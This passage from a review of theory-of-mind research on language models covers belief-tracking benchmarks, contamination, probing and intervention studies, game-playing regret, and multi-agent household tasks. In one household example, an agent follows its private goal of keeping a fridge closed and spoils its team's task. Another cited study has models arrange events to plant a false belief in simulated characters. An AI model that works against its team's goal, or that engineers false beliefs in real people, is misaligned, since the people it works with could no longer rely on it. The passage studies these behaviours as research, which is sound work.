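### Earlier beliefs and current beliefs

FANToM tests whether a model can keep track of who missed what in a conversation. People also change their minds as they talk, and a listener then has to know what they used to think to follow the discussion. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, used 5,794 multiple-choice questions about two-character conversations to test whether models can track such changes. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same evening, but learns halfway through that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The questions cover what Alex believed before learning this, what he believes afterwards, and when his belief changed.

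Averaged over six models, accuracy was 63.9% for the current belief but only 27.7% for the earlier one, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models correctly identified when the belief had changed 67.5% of the time, so they often detected the change but could not recover the earlier belief. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly. A score that far below chance suggests that it favored a particular wrong option, perhaps the newer belief, which is one of the options in the restaurant example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with recency effects in human memory, in which new information interferes with recalling the old.

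This is good evidence of a weakness in the models Nguyen and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B but no reasoning models. It is weaker evidence about current models, since reasoning models might be better at going back over a conversation step by step. The study also did not compare the models with people, and language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions. The result still shows a gap in the classic tests. A model can pass the Sally-Anne task if it correctly identifies what Sally believes now, but a person explaining a misunderstanding needs to know what each side believed earlier.

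### Wider batteries in 2026

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English across 46 kinds of task. Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 scored around 50%, and the best of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. On tasks that earlier test sets already covered, accuracy was near 90% to 100% for most questions. The newly added tasks were harder, and second-order false beliefs remained harder than first-order ones.

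Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, and worst on perception, where the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores below chance usually mean that models are making a consistent mistake, and here they may be answering from the wrong person's viewpoint. Human annotators agreed with one another on all the perception tasks. One of these tasks requires imagining a scene from where someone else is standing. Its questions came from only five templates with the names of objects changed, so a low score shows a real difficulty but gives little evidence of how widely it extends.

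Abilities also appear in a different order than in children. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master late, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether the model understands that someone who has looked at a thing knows about it. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on patterns in language and lack understanding that comes from perceiving the world. Another possible reason is that writers describe hidden feelings at length but seldom explain that a person who looks into a box knows what is in it. Both explanations are consistent with the story of the flower on the suitcase and with Thought Tracing, where much of the benefit came from making a model work out what a character had perceived.

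Two features of CogToM limit what its scores show about the best current systems. First, the models had to reply with only the letter of an option, so they could not write out their reasoning beforehand. Reasoning made a clear difference in de Haan and colleagues' altered stories. Second, GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items from examples supplied by the researchers. When its answers disagreed with those of the human annotators, an expert revised or discarded the item. This may have removed some of the questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong, which would favour it over the other models.

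Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared five models with people on an adapted version of Strange Stories, varying how many useful clues and how much distracting information each text contained. Earlier and smaller models did much worse with fewer clues, and distractions affected them somewhat. GPT-4o did about as well as people even in the hardest conditions, which counts against the idea that every model passes by reacting to obvious hints. But GPT-4o's performance depends heavily on the test, since it scored only 11.1% on the strict FANToM measure.

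### When a model has read the test

All of these scores could be too high if the models had already read the questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out because companies train models on enormous collections of text that outsiders can't search. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a share *s* of the rest right by its own ability. Its score is then

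*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

A model that has memorised none of the test and answers 80% of it correctly gets the same score as one that has memorised half and answers only 60% of the rest correctly, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

Kosinski guarded against contamination by having an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the stories in August 2021. The models he tested were trained on data collected before September 2021. This protected only the first results, because the stories are now public. De Haan and colleagues' new stories offered the same temporary protection. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes a growing demand for tests designed to resist contamination.

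In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) describe StorySim, a program that generates new stories for every test from a plan of where each character is and what each one sees. For comparison, it also produces questions about the state of the world that don't involve anyone's beliefs. Most models did better on these than on the questions about beliefs, so difficulty in following the story did not fully explain their errors. Larger models did not always do better. Some models reasoned more accurately about a person than about an inanimate object in the same role, which suggests that the wording affected them as well as the logic.

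Even when a test story has new names and objects, a model that has read thousands of Sally-Anne stories may know how they usually end. This familiarity raises its score on standard stories and lowers it on altered ones, where the usual ending is wrong. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of familiarity by comparing the same model's scores on matched pairs of standard and altered stories. Training a model directly on a set of test questions has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues trained a model on part of FANToM, and it beat people on some individual kinds of question but still scored well below them when it had to get every answer in a set right.

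None of these results covers models released in the second half of 2026. Those models may have been trained on de Haan and colleagues' stories, which have been public since January. If one of them answers that Adu will look for his flower on the suitcase, researchers will need a new story to test whether it inferred what he could see.

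## Whether a model's answers come from one consistent account of other minds

A model could answer most questions about beliefs correctly by relying on many separate habits. It might predict that people will look for things where they left them, choose food they like, and want whatever is at the end of a long walk. Each habit works in some stories, but nothing connects them. Another habit works for some higher-order questions. When asked where Ann thinks Bob thinks the keys are, a model can say where Bob thinks they are, and it will be right whenever Ann is right about Bob. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore sorts such questions by whether a simpler question has the same answer.

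A single causal model of minds would make the answers consistent, because it would apply the same rules to every story, whether it was predicting an action or inferring the reasons for one, as in inverse planning. Its mistakes should also recur across stories. If it exaggerates how much people dislike effort, it should infer an unusually strong desire whenever someone makes an effort.

### Fruit containers and a film festival

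Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for these connections. In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one of them. He will open one container and take a piece of fruit. Nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of desires and nine arrangements of the actual contents make 243 combinations. The researchers asked GPT-4o about all of them and recorded the probability it gave to each container.

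The actual contents should make no difference, because Jason hasn't seen them. That leaves 27 distinct decisions. A rational Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks it has something he likes and the box doesn't, which is true in four of the 27. The right answer is "box" in the other 23, or about 85% of the time.

To test for coherence, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple rule-based models. One model used beliefs, desires and costs, and the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o's answers most closely matched those of the model that used all three. They were less similar to those of a rule that always picks the nearby box, so GPT-4o must have correctly predicted in at least some cases that Jason would cross the room.

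The test of abstractness used the same problem in a new setting, a foreign film festival. The character doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours, so he can see only one. Each film is action, romance or a mixture. The early film corresponds to the nearby box, the wait to the walk, and the genres to the fruits. GPT-4o's predictions again agreed most with the full model, but less closely than before.

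The researchers then compared GPT-4o's answers across the two settings. They also asked it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both from his actions.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

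Muchovej and colleagues argue that one abstract model of minds would give correlations close to 1. The correlation for desires is close to zero, so GPT-4o's inferences about someone's taste in fruit barely predict its inferences about his taste in films.

A correlation as low as the 0.48 for actions can occur even when answers in the two settings usually match, if most answers are the same. For example, if a model chose the costly option in 36 of the 243 cases in each setting and gave matching answers in 211 cases, the correlation would be 0.48. But much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions would match in about 182 cases.

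The high correlation for beliefs shows that GPT-4o did something similar in both settings, but not that it inferred beliefs correctly. It may not have used the character's behaviour at all. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs, the prompt also included what the containers or films really were, so a model that always treated the character's beliefs as true would give matching answers in both settings.

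### Predicting an action and explaining it

The third test checked consistency within one setting. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions of what Jason would do to calculate what it should infer from his actions. Suppose it predicts that Jason will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he thinks the box has only oranges, which he dislikes, and 0.1 if he thinks it has apples. If the two beliefs are equally likely at first, then after seeing him walk to the basket, it should assign 90% probability to his expecting oranges. If it answers 50% when asked directly, its prediction and its explanation do not come from the same model of Jason.

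A system might have a causal model without following Bayes' rule, so Muchovej and colleagues added a less strict test. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action. Several mental states can explain the same action, and GPT-4o could pass with any of them. It fell short of near-perfect agreement on both tests and in both settings. The researchers conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences. The tests don't support a conclusion that strong, because predictions and inferences that fall short of near-perfect agreement could still be partly related.

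They also never showed that people meet the standard. A sensible person may well not, because the two settings are not quite equivalent. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box and ignore the oranges, but someone who likes only action films cannot skip the romance in an action-romance. He might reasonably wait 85 minutes for a pure action film. If a perfectly consistent reasoner made the character wait in exactly those cases and otherwise followed the full model, its predicted actions in the two settings would have a correlation of only 0.78. GPT-4o's 0.48 is still well below that, but much closer to it than to 1.

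Some of the backward questions also lack a good answer. The researchers used every combination, including ones in which Jason thinks both containers hold only apples and walks to the far one anyway. No set of likes and dislikes makes that walk rational. By the full model's rules, 45 of the 162 questions about desires and 9 of the 54 about beliefs have no good answer. GPT-4o's answers to these may be close to arbitrary, which could help explain why the results for desires were the worst.

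These objections weaken the case for a complete absence of theory of mind more than they weaken the finding of inconsistency. A single model of minds would have to be very noisy to produce a correlation of 0.18. However, the team tested only one system, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, but no one appears to have repeated the tests on newer ones. Reasoning models could plausibly be more consistent, because they can work out what Jason would do under each belief before they explain his walk. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) asks whether models released since 2024 have usable causal models of minds, but uses a task that requires them to act on mental states.

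### Writing down who believes what

Another approach is to ask a model for everything that should support its answer. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) gave models 895 short stories from ToMBench and asked them to list the relevant facts and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The reference lists have 22,343 entries, about 25 per story. The team scored the models' lists separately from their answers to the ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

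The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's entries that match the reference list) with recall (the share of the reference list that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged an F1 of 61.6%. A model would score about the same if it wrote 20 entries for a story with 25 and got 14 of them right, for a precision of 70%, a recall of 56% and an F1 of 62%. Models were better at listing facts than at identifying which character believed them.

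In a second task, the models received the reference entries and labelled each one in seven ways, such as whether the belief was true and how the character had acquired it. The best overall accuracy was 86%. The models had particular trouble labelling information as private, shared between some characters or known to all, scoring between 56% and 75%. They had a similar difficulty in the story of the flower on the suitcase, where they failed to work out what Adu could see.

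Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but had listed an absent character as knowing what happened while he was away. These cases are direct evidence that correct answers need not come from a correct account of who knows what. The average scores are less clear evidence. Google's Gemma-3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the two tasks measure different things. But the other eight models rank similarly on both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the apparent difference between the tasks depends heavily on Gemma.

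The absolute scores also depend on other language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether entries matched. When the team replaced GPT-5 with a Llama model that agreed less often with human judges, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. On 21 stories with lists written by people, Claude reached an F1 of only 73%, even with more detailed instructions than the tested models received. People can reasonably disagree about which beliefs in a story are worth listing, so a score of 62% does not mean that a model missed 38% of what the characters think.

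### Finding a belief inside the network

A model's lists are still answers, and it could produce them by habit too. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. As in Andreas's work on authors, a probe can show that this activity contains information about a belief, but the network may not use that information, just as the colour of a parcel's label may reveal which shop sent it even if the sorting machine reads only the barcode. To show that the network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activity.

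Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and gave both to Mistral-7B, a small language model. They then trained probes to say whether the statement was true and, separately, whether Noor would think so. If *x* is the list of numbers that one part of the network produces, the probe's estimate is

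*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are fitted to examples and σ turns the result into a probability. They trained one such probe for every attention head, a component that moves information between words.

A linear probe could predict from many attention heads whether the statement was true. It could not predict Noor's view from most heads, but for some in the middle layers it was right more than 80% of the time. Noor believes the almond-milk statement if she saw the swap and the oat-milk statement if she didn't, so predicting her view requires both the milk named in the statement and whether the story contains the words "does not see". A linear probe can't combine these in this way itself, so the network must already have done so. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that takes video.

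The probes show only that this information is present in the model. To test whether the model uses it, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect, so the direction mattered. Shifts towards "Noor believes this", regardless of whether the belief was true, also had little effect.

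The push raised one score and lowered the other, which would also happen if it just made the model assume that people are mistaken. The best check is how often the model answered both versions of the same story correctly. For Mistral this rose from 31% to 58%, so the push did more than trade one kind of error for another. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it went from 37% to 38%, and a random push gave 40%. The evidence that the network uses a representation of belief is therefore good for Mistral and weak for DeepSeek.

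The study also gives some evidence on whether a model's different answers come from one account of other minds. Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with questions about belief to other tasks. Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% at predicting what a mistaken character would do, and from 22% to 38% at inferring a false belief from an action. The tasks therefore share something, though both scores remained below the 50% expected from guessing. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of others' beliefs become more reliable in larger models, but that they shift with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, while the representation of what is actually true is more stable. This sensitivity to the prompt fits the finding that small changes to a story can alter a model's answer.

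### How a model retrieves a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B gets from a story to an answer. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

The model first marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. It then attaches the marks for Bob and the jar to the first drink, and those for Carla and the cup to the second. When the question is about Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to retrieve the matching drink's position, and only later retrieves the word at that position. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

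They established this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's activity from its run on one story into its run on another. Suppose the first story is the one above, where the answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second run into the first. If that activity contained the name of the drink, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the position "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink from the first story and output "beer", which is the answer to neither question.

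Copying the activity in layers 34 to 52 made the model output "beer", while copying it after layer 56 made it output "tea". The "beer" result shows that the model uses the position to produce its answer, and it would be hard to explain if the intervention had merely disrupted the model. A probe could have found the position in layers 34 to 52, but it could not have shown that the model uses it.

When the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback adds her actions to what Bob knows. When the researchers copied the model's activity from a story in which one character could observe the other into a story in which he could not, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen. This step most resembles theory of mind, because it links what someone believes to what he could see. Exactly what the model retrieves here is less certain, because stories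 with only two characters leave several possibilities open.

The evidence that the model uses this mechanism is strong but covers a narrow task. Each experiment used 80 simple stories the model already answered questions about correctly, with explicit statements of who could see whom. Models failed on altered stories mostly when they had to infer who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models and in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used. The mechanism does not involve desires or costs, so it could supply the beliefs for a causal model of minds without being one.

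### Beliefs, paintings and the past

The mechanism may be general rather than specific to minds. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small models pairs of sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replaced the painting with a person's belief, a dream, a film or the past. The researchers searched for a small set of directions in the network's activity that determined which colour the model gave. Directions found with one kind of sentence worked far better on the other kinds than random directions did. The models seem to store "Alice believes the cup is green" in much the same way as "in the painting, the cup is green".

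This recalls Zaitchik's photograph test, which asks children about an out-of-date picture to see whether their difficulty is specific to minds. A model that uses the same mechanism for beliefs and pictures could pass both the belief and photograph tests without any understanding particular to minds. But Steele and colleagues' sentences state the belief directly, so the models never had to infer it from what someone saw. A model could use a mind-specific process to work out what Alice believes, then store the result using the shared mechanism.

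Steele and colleagues also warn that in such searches, researchers with enough freedom in how they match a network's activity to an algorithm can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm. They therefore limited themselves to simple linear directions and compared them with random ones. The directions also transferred to new kinds of sentence, which is reassuring because directions that merely fitted their training examples would be unlikely to do so.

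*Mechanist* (2026) identifies attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small model trained only to predict text, that help it separate what is true from what someone believes. Switching these heads off affected the model's ability to do this, and the size of the effect changed in step with that ability during training. This is evidence that the model uses the heads, and it suggests that learning to predict text is enough for some mechanisms for tracking beliefs to form.

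### Disturbing a few parameters

Damage to a general ability can easily look like damage to theory of mind. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the parameters that most affected performance on belief questions, excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with average values. In Llama 3 8B, changing at most 0.003% of the parameters this way lowered the average score on Kosinski's tasks from 62% to 49%, while random changes had no such effect.

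The same change also made models worse at copying text, and most of them did worse on a test of general knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these models track word order. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, a model that handles word order differently. Taking away someone's reading glasses would also lower her score on a written false-belief test, without affecting her theory of mind. The experiment shows that the models need these parameters to answer belief questions, but it does not locate a representation of belief or show that the models use one.

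### Reporting a fact and reasoning from it

None of these interventions tested whether the same representation underlies a model's predictions and its explanations. Steele and colleagues come closest, with a task that doesn't involve beliefs. They gave the models a rule that sorts objects by colour, for example one that sends red cups to one person and blue cups to another. The directions that controlled which colour a model reported differed from those that controlled who it said should get the cup. Changing the model's answer about who should get the cup did not change the reported colour to match.

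If beliefs work the same way, a model's answer about what Jason thinks is in the box could be correct even though its prediction of his next move doesn't depend on that belief. Researchers could test this in the fruit-container setting by altering the model's representation of Jason's belief, then asking it what he thinks and what he will do. If both answers come from a single causal model, they should change together.

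## Acting on what others know and believe

A language model may correctly state what someone believes but ignore that belief when interacting with them. Most tests of theory of mind don't measure this, because the model only answers questions about a story and doesn't take part in it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are therefore misleading for language models. When a person correctly predicts what a colleague will do, we usually assume she will use the prediction to decide her own actions. Riemer and colleagues found that language models often don't, so the researchers measure the ability to predict separately from the ability to act on predictions.

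### Prediction error and regret

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how well a model predicts its partner's actions. Suppose it deals with the same partner for *T* rounds. If *a*ₜ is the partner's action in round *t* and *â*ₜ is the model's prediction of it, the measure is the share of predictions that were wrong:

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ [*â*ₜ ≠ *a*ₜ]

The bracket equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. The general definition also covers predictions about beliefs, intentions or emotions.

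For functional theory of mind, or acting to suit one's partner, the measure is regret, the reward that the model missed. If *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t* and *b*ₜ is the reward it would have had from the best possible policy against this partner, then

Δ = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Dividing Δ by *T* gives the regret per round.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, the best policy is to always play Paper, which earns 1 point a round. Game theorists recommend random play against an unknown opponent because no strategy can beat it in the long run. Against this partner, however, random play wins, ties and loses equally often, so it earns 0 points a round on average.

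Regret is informative about theory of mind only if different partners call for different actions. Riemer and colleagues check this by drawing two partners at random and playing the best response to the first against the second. When each partner always repeats one of the three moves, this mistake loses an average of 1 point a round. The loss would be zero in a game where one policy was best against every partner.

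### A hundred rounds against a predictable partner

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against partners who always made the same move. They compared the models with a simple program that keeps a table of how well each move has worked.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
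| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLAMA-2 70B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, predicted its partner's move correctly 92.1% of the time but played only a little better than random. If it had acted on its predictions, each wrong one would have led to a tie or a loss and lowered its score by 1.5 points on average. Since 7.9% of its predictions were wrong, its regret would have been 0.079 × 1.5 ≈ 0.119.

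The model made its predictions by continuing a written record of the game, and if the record lists "Rock" in every round, the next word is obvious. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the same task was posed as a question, and to 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it reasoned step by step first. Its high score therefore showed that it could complete a sequence, but was much weaker evidence that it had a prediction available when choosing a move and ignored it.

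### Telling a model what its partner will do

Giving a model a prediction tests whether the lack of one is the problem. Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral its own prediction, which was right 92% of the time, before it chose. Its regret was still 0.643, although following the predictions would have reduced it to only 0.119.

They then told a stronger model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play. The model's regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the most points. The table-based learner, which was given neither the partner's move nor the rules of the game, had a regret of 0.083. Removing the payoffs from the prompt lowered Llama 3's regret to 0.103. Removing the record of earlier rounds instead of the payoffs raised it to 1.275, worse than random play. The model seems to have relied on what had worked before and had trouble using the payoffs to find the best move.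 A failure to understand the partner cannot explain this, because the prompt stated the partner's move.

No prompting method worked in every game. Showing Llama 3 three examples of good reasoning reduced its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors from 0.213 to 0.121. The same method raised its regret from 0.892 to 2.773 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate.

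Regret is also harder to interpret in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a partner who always cooperates, the highest-scoring policy is to betray them every round, so a model that cooperates builds up regret even if it understands its partner perfectly. Rock, Paper, Scissors doesn't have this problem because it has no cooperative move.

The smaller reasoning model in the last row of the table, which learned from DeepSeek-R1, played slightly better than the table-based learner although its predictions were poor. A player can do well against a fixed partner without predicting anything. For example, it can repeat any move that wins and otherwise try another, without considering the partner at all. At worst, a player following this rule loses once, ties once and then wins every round, for a regret of 3 points in 100 rounds, or 0.03 a round. This is lower than the regret of every player in the table.

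Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by behaviour alone, so low regret in this game counts as having it. It does not meet Quesque and Rossetti's condition that no simpler process could explain success. Partners who react to the model's moves are a better test. When the partner copied the model's previous moves, the reasoning model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the table-based learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model's regret was 4.789 and the learner's was 0.248. The model did better than the learner in a third game, where the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

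Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some purposes, such as advising a person who will make the decision herself.

### From inferring a belief to applying it

In the games, there is a wide gap between predicting a partner's next move and choosing one's own. *SimpleToM*, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), looks for a gap between a model's answers to different questions about a short story. Suppose Mary takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A researcher can ask the model whether Mary knows that the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or complain, and whether paying for it was reasonable. The first question asks about Mary's belief, and the other two require the model to take that belief into account without being reminded of it.

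*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as confirming a stark gap between inferring a mental state and applying the inference. Predicting that Mary will pay is still literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definitions. Models can therefore fail to apply a belief they have inferred even when they have no decision of their own to make, as one would expect if their answers do not come from a single causal model of minds.

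### Household tasks with private information

Juneja and colleagues built a test that requires models to act on what their partners know. In a simulated house, two to four agents, usually three, work together on tasks such as putting objects in the right places. Each agent has private information and is barred from some rooms. It can send only a few messages, and in many tasks only to certain partners. Some tasks also give agents private goals. After each attempt, the researchers ask every agent questions such as whether a partner thinks the fridge is open.

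In one task, the first agent knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, a room it cannot enter. It spends the first 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. The second agent guesses cabinet 40 and asks the third to put the frame there. The first agent sends the right number in turn 16, when the attempt is almost over. It could have avoided this delay by considering early on what its partners would do without the number.

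A team could also fail because its agents are bad at finding and moving objects. To rule this out, the researchers ran every task with all secrets shared among the agents and kept it only if the team succeeded. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible to complete even with full information. In the real test, agents had twice as many turns and messages as in the check.

Each model tried every task three times. The researchers emphasise Pass^3, the share of tasks a model solves in all three attempts, because a single success may be luck. If a model had the same chance *p* of solving every task and its attempts were independent, its Pass^3 would be *p*³, so a model that succeeded half the time would score 12.5%.

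On the hard set of tasks, all seven models scored 0.0% on Pass^3 but answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

### Does the result show a gap?

The two headline figures measure different things, because 0.0% counts only tasks solved in all three attempts and 45.0% is an average over single attempts. The table below gives both measures for acting and answering, averaged over the seven models.

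| Tasks and measure | Acting | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, average | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Standard, Pass^3 | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Hard, average | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Hard, Pass^3 | 0.0% | 16.4% |

There is still a large gap on the hard tasks, 5.2% against 45.0%, but none on the standard tasks. Google's Gemini-Flash acted successfully in 42.5% of its attempts and answered correctly in 27.5%, while OpenAI's o3 acted successfully in 12.5% and answered correctly in 34.2%. Three of the models had missing runs, which the researchers counted as failures, but the four with complete runs had similar results.

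How the researchers produced the hard tasks could explain much of the difference. A language model wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and current models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. According to an appendix, a task also qualified only if the target model failed it with private information and passed it with all secrets shared. Both steps select for failure in acting but not in answering.

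Suppose a model acts correctly on half of all tasks and answers questions correctly on half, and that success at one is unrelated to success at the other. If researchers keep only the tasks on which it acted wrongly, it will probably act wrongly on most of them again but still answer about half the questions correctly. The selected tasks would show a large gap between two abilities that were equally strong across all the tasks.

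This is only part of the explanation, because models other than the targets (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2) also did badly. Gemini-Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% on the standard tasks to 6.7% on the hard ones, so the hard tasks are evidently hard for models in general. But all seven models answered the belief questions better on the hard set than on the standard set. If the hard tasks were harder because agents had to keep track of who knows what, we would expect those answers to get worse. The belief questions in the hard set may be easier, or less relevant to what the agents must do.

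The number of tasks is uncertain too. Juneja and colleagues describe 150 tasks in each set, but the percentages fit 40. Gemini-Pro solved 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, which is exactly 25 out of 40 but 93.75 out of 150. The standard errors point to the same number. For a success rate *p* over *n* attempts, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For Gemini-Pro's score of 39.2%, the standard error is the reported 4.5 points if there were 120 attempts (40 tasks, three attempts each), but 2.3 points if there were 450. The results therefore probably come from a sample of each set. With a sample of 40 tasks, a model that solves 5% of such tasks every time would still have about a 13% chance of scoring zero on Pass^3.

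The researchers also read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to failures of coordination, such as withholding a fact that a partner needed or asking a partner to work in a room it could not enter. Some of these attributions are questionable. In 8 of the 40, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that a teammate knew. In their example, an agent opens a fridge and tells nobody. But success depends only on the physical state of the house, and the fridge was open as required. In its last message, the agent said that the team still needed to find a bottle, which is a more likely reason for the failure.

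In another example, the team needs the fridge open, but one agent has a private goal of keeping it closed. The agent announces that it will close the fridge, then does so. This spoils the team's task, but the agent may have understood its partners well and put its own instructions first.

### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compares acting and answering more cleanly. It reverses the Sally-Anne test so that the model plays Anne and has to create the false belief. In a typical task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The model can move people and objects between rooms but cannot persuade anyone by talking to them. One solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only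 then move the laptop to reception.

For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story that led to the same situation, and asked the model where everything was and what everyone believed. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly, just as it had to meet every part of the goal when acting. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| | Answering | Acting |
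|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Three of the four models show a large gap between answering and acting, and here the gap cannot come from selecting tasks that models had failed. The fourth, GPT-5, shows no gap. It was the weakest at answering and by far the best at acting, so the answers would have been a poor basis for choosing a model for the task.

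They were also a poor guide to which tasks GPT-5 would get right. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, close to the 269 or so we would expect if success at one version were unrelated to success at the other. It passed 74 tasks when acting that it failed when answering. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at problems presented in that form.

False beliefs were much harder to produce than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false-belief goal were about a sixth of the odds with a true-belief goal, which would turn a 90% success rate into one of about 60%. When Sonnet only had to answer questions, false beliefs made no clear difference. To produce a false belief, the model has to do things in the right order, because the laptop has to move after Olivia has seen it and left. The model also has to work out what she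 must not see, so the result could reflect weak planning as well as weak social reasoning.

GPT-5's advantage over people should be interpreted with some caution. The participants were 40 people recruited online who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged pictures around a screen while the models typed commands. The other characters also go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see, whereas real people might question why they keep being sent to the same place. GPT-5 can evidently use other people's beliefs in its plans when it knows the rules for how those beliefs form.

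### Choosing the same word

Slater's models had full control over the other characters. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which two players must coordinate without contact. Two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the entrance because each expects the other to think of it. Such a place is called a Schelling point, and the best one depends on what each person knows about the other.

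In the experiment, two copies of the same model each have a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word. A tailor and a surgeon, for example, see "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". What they should choose depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both.
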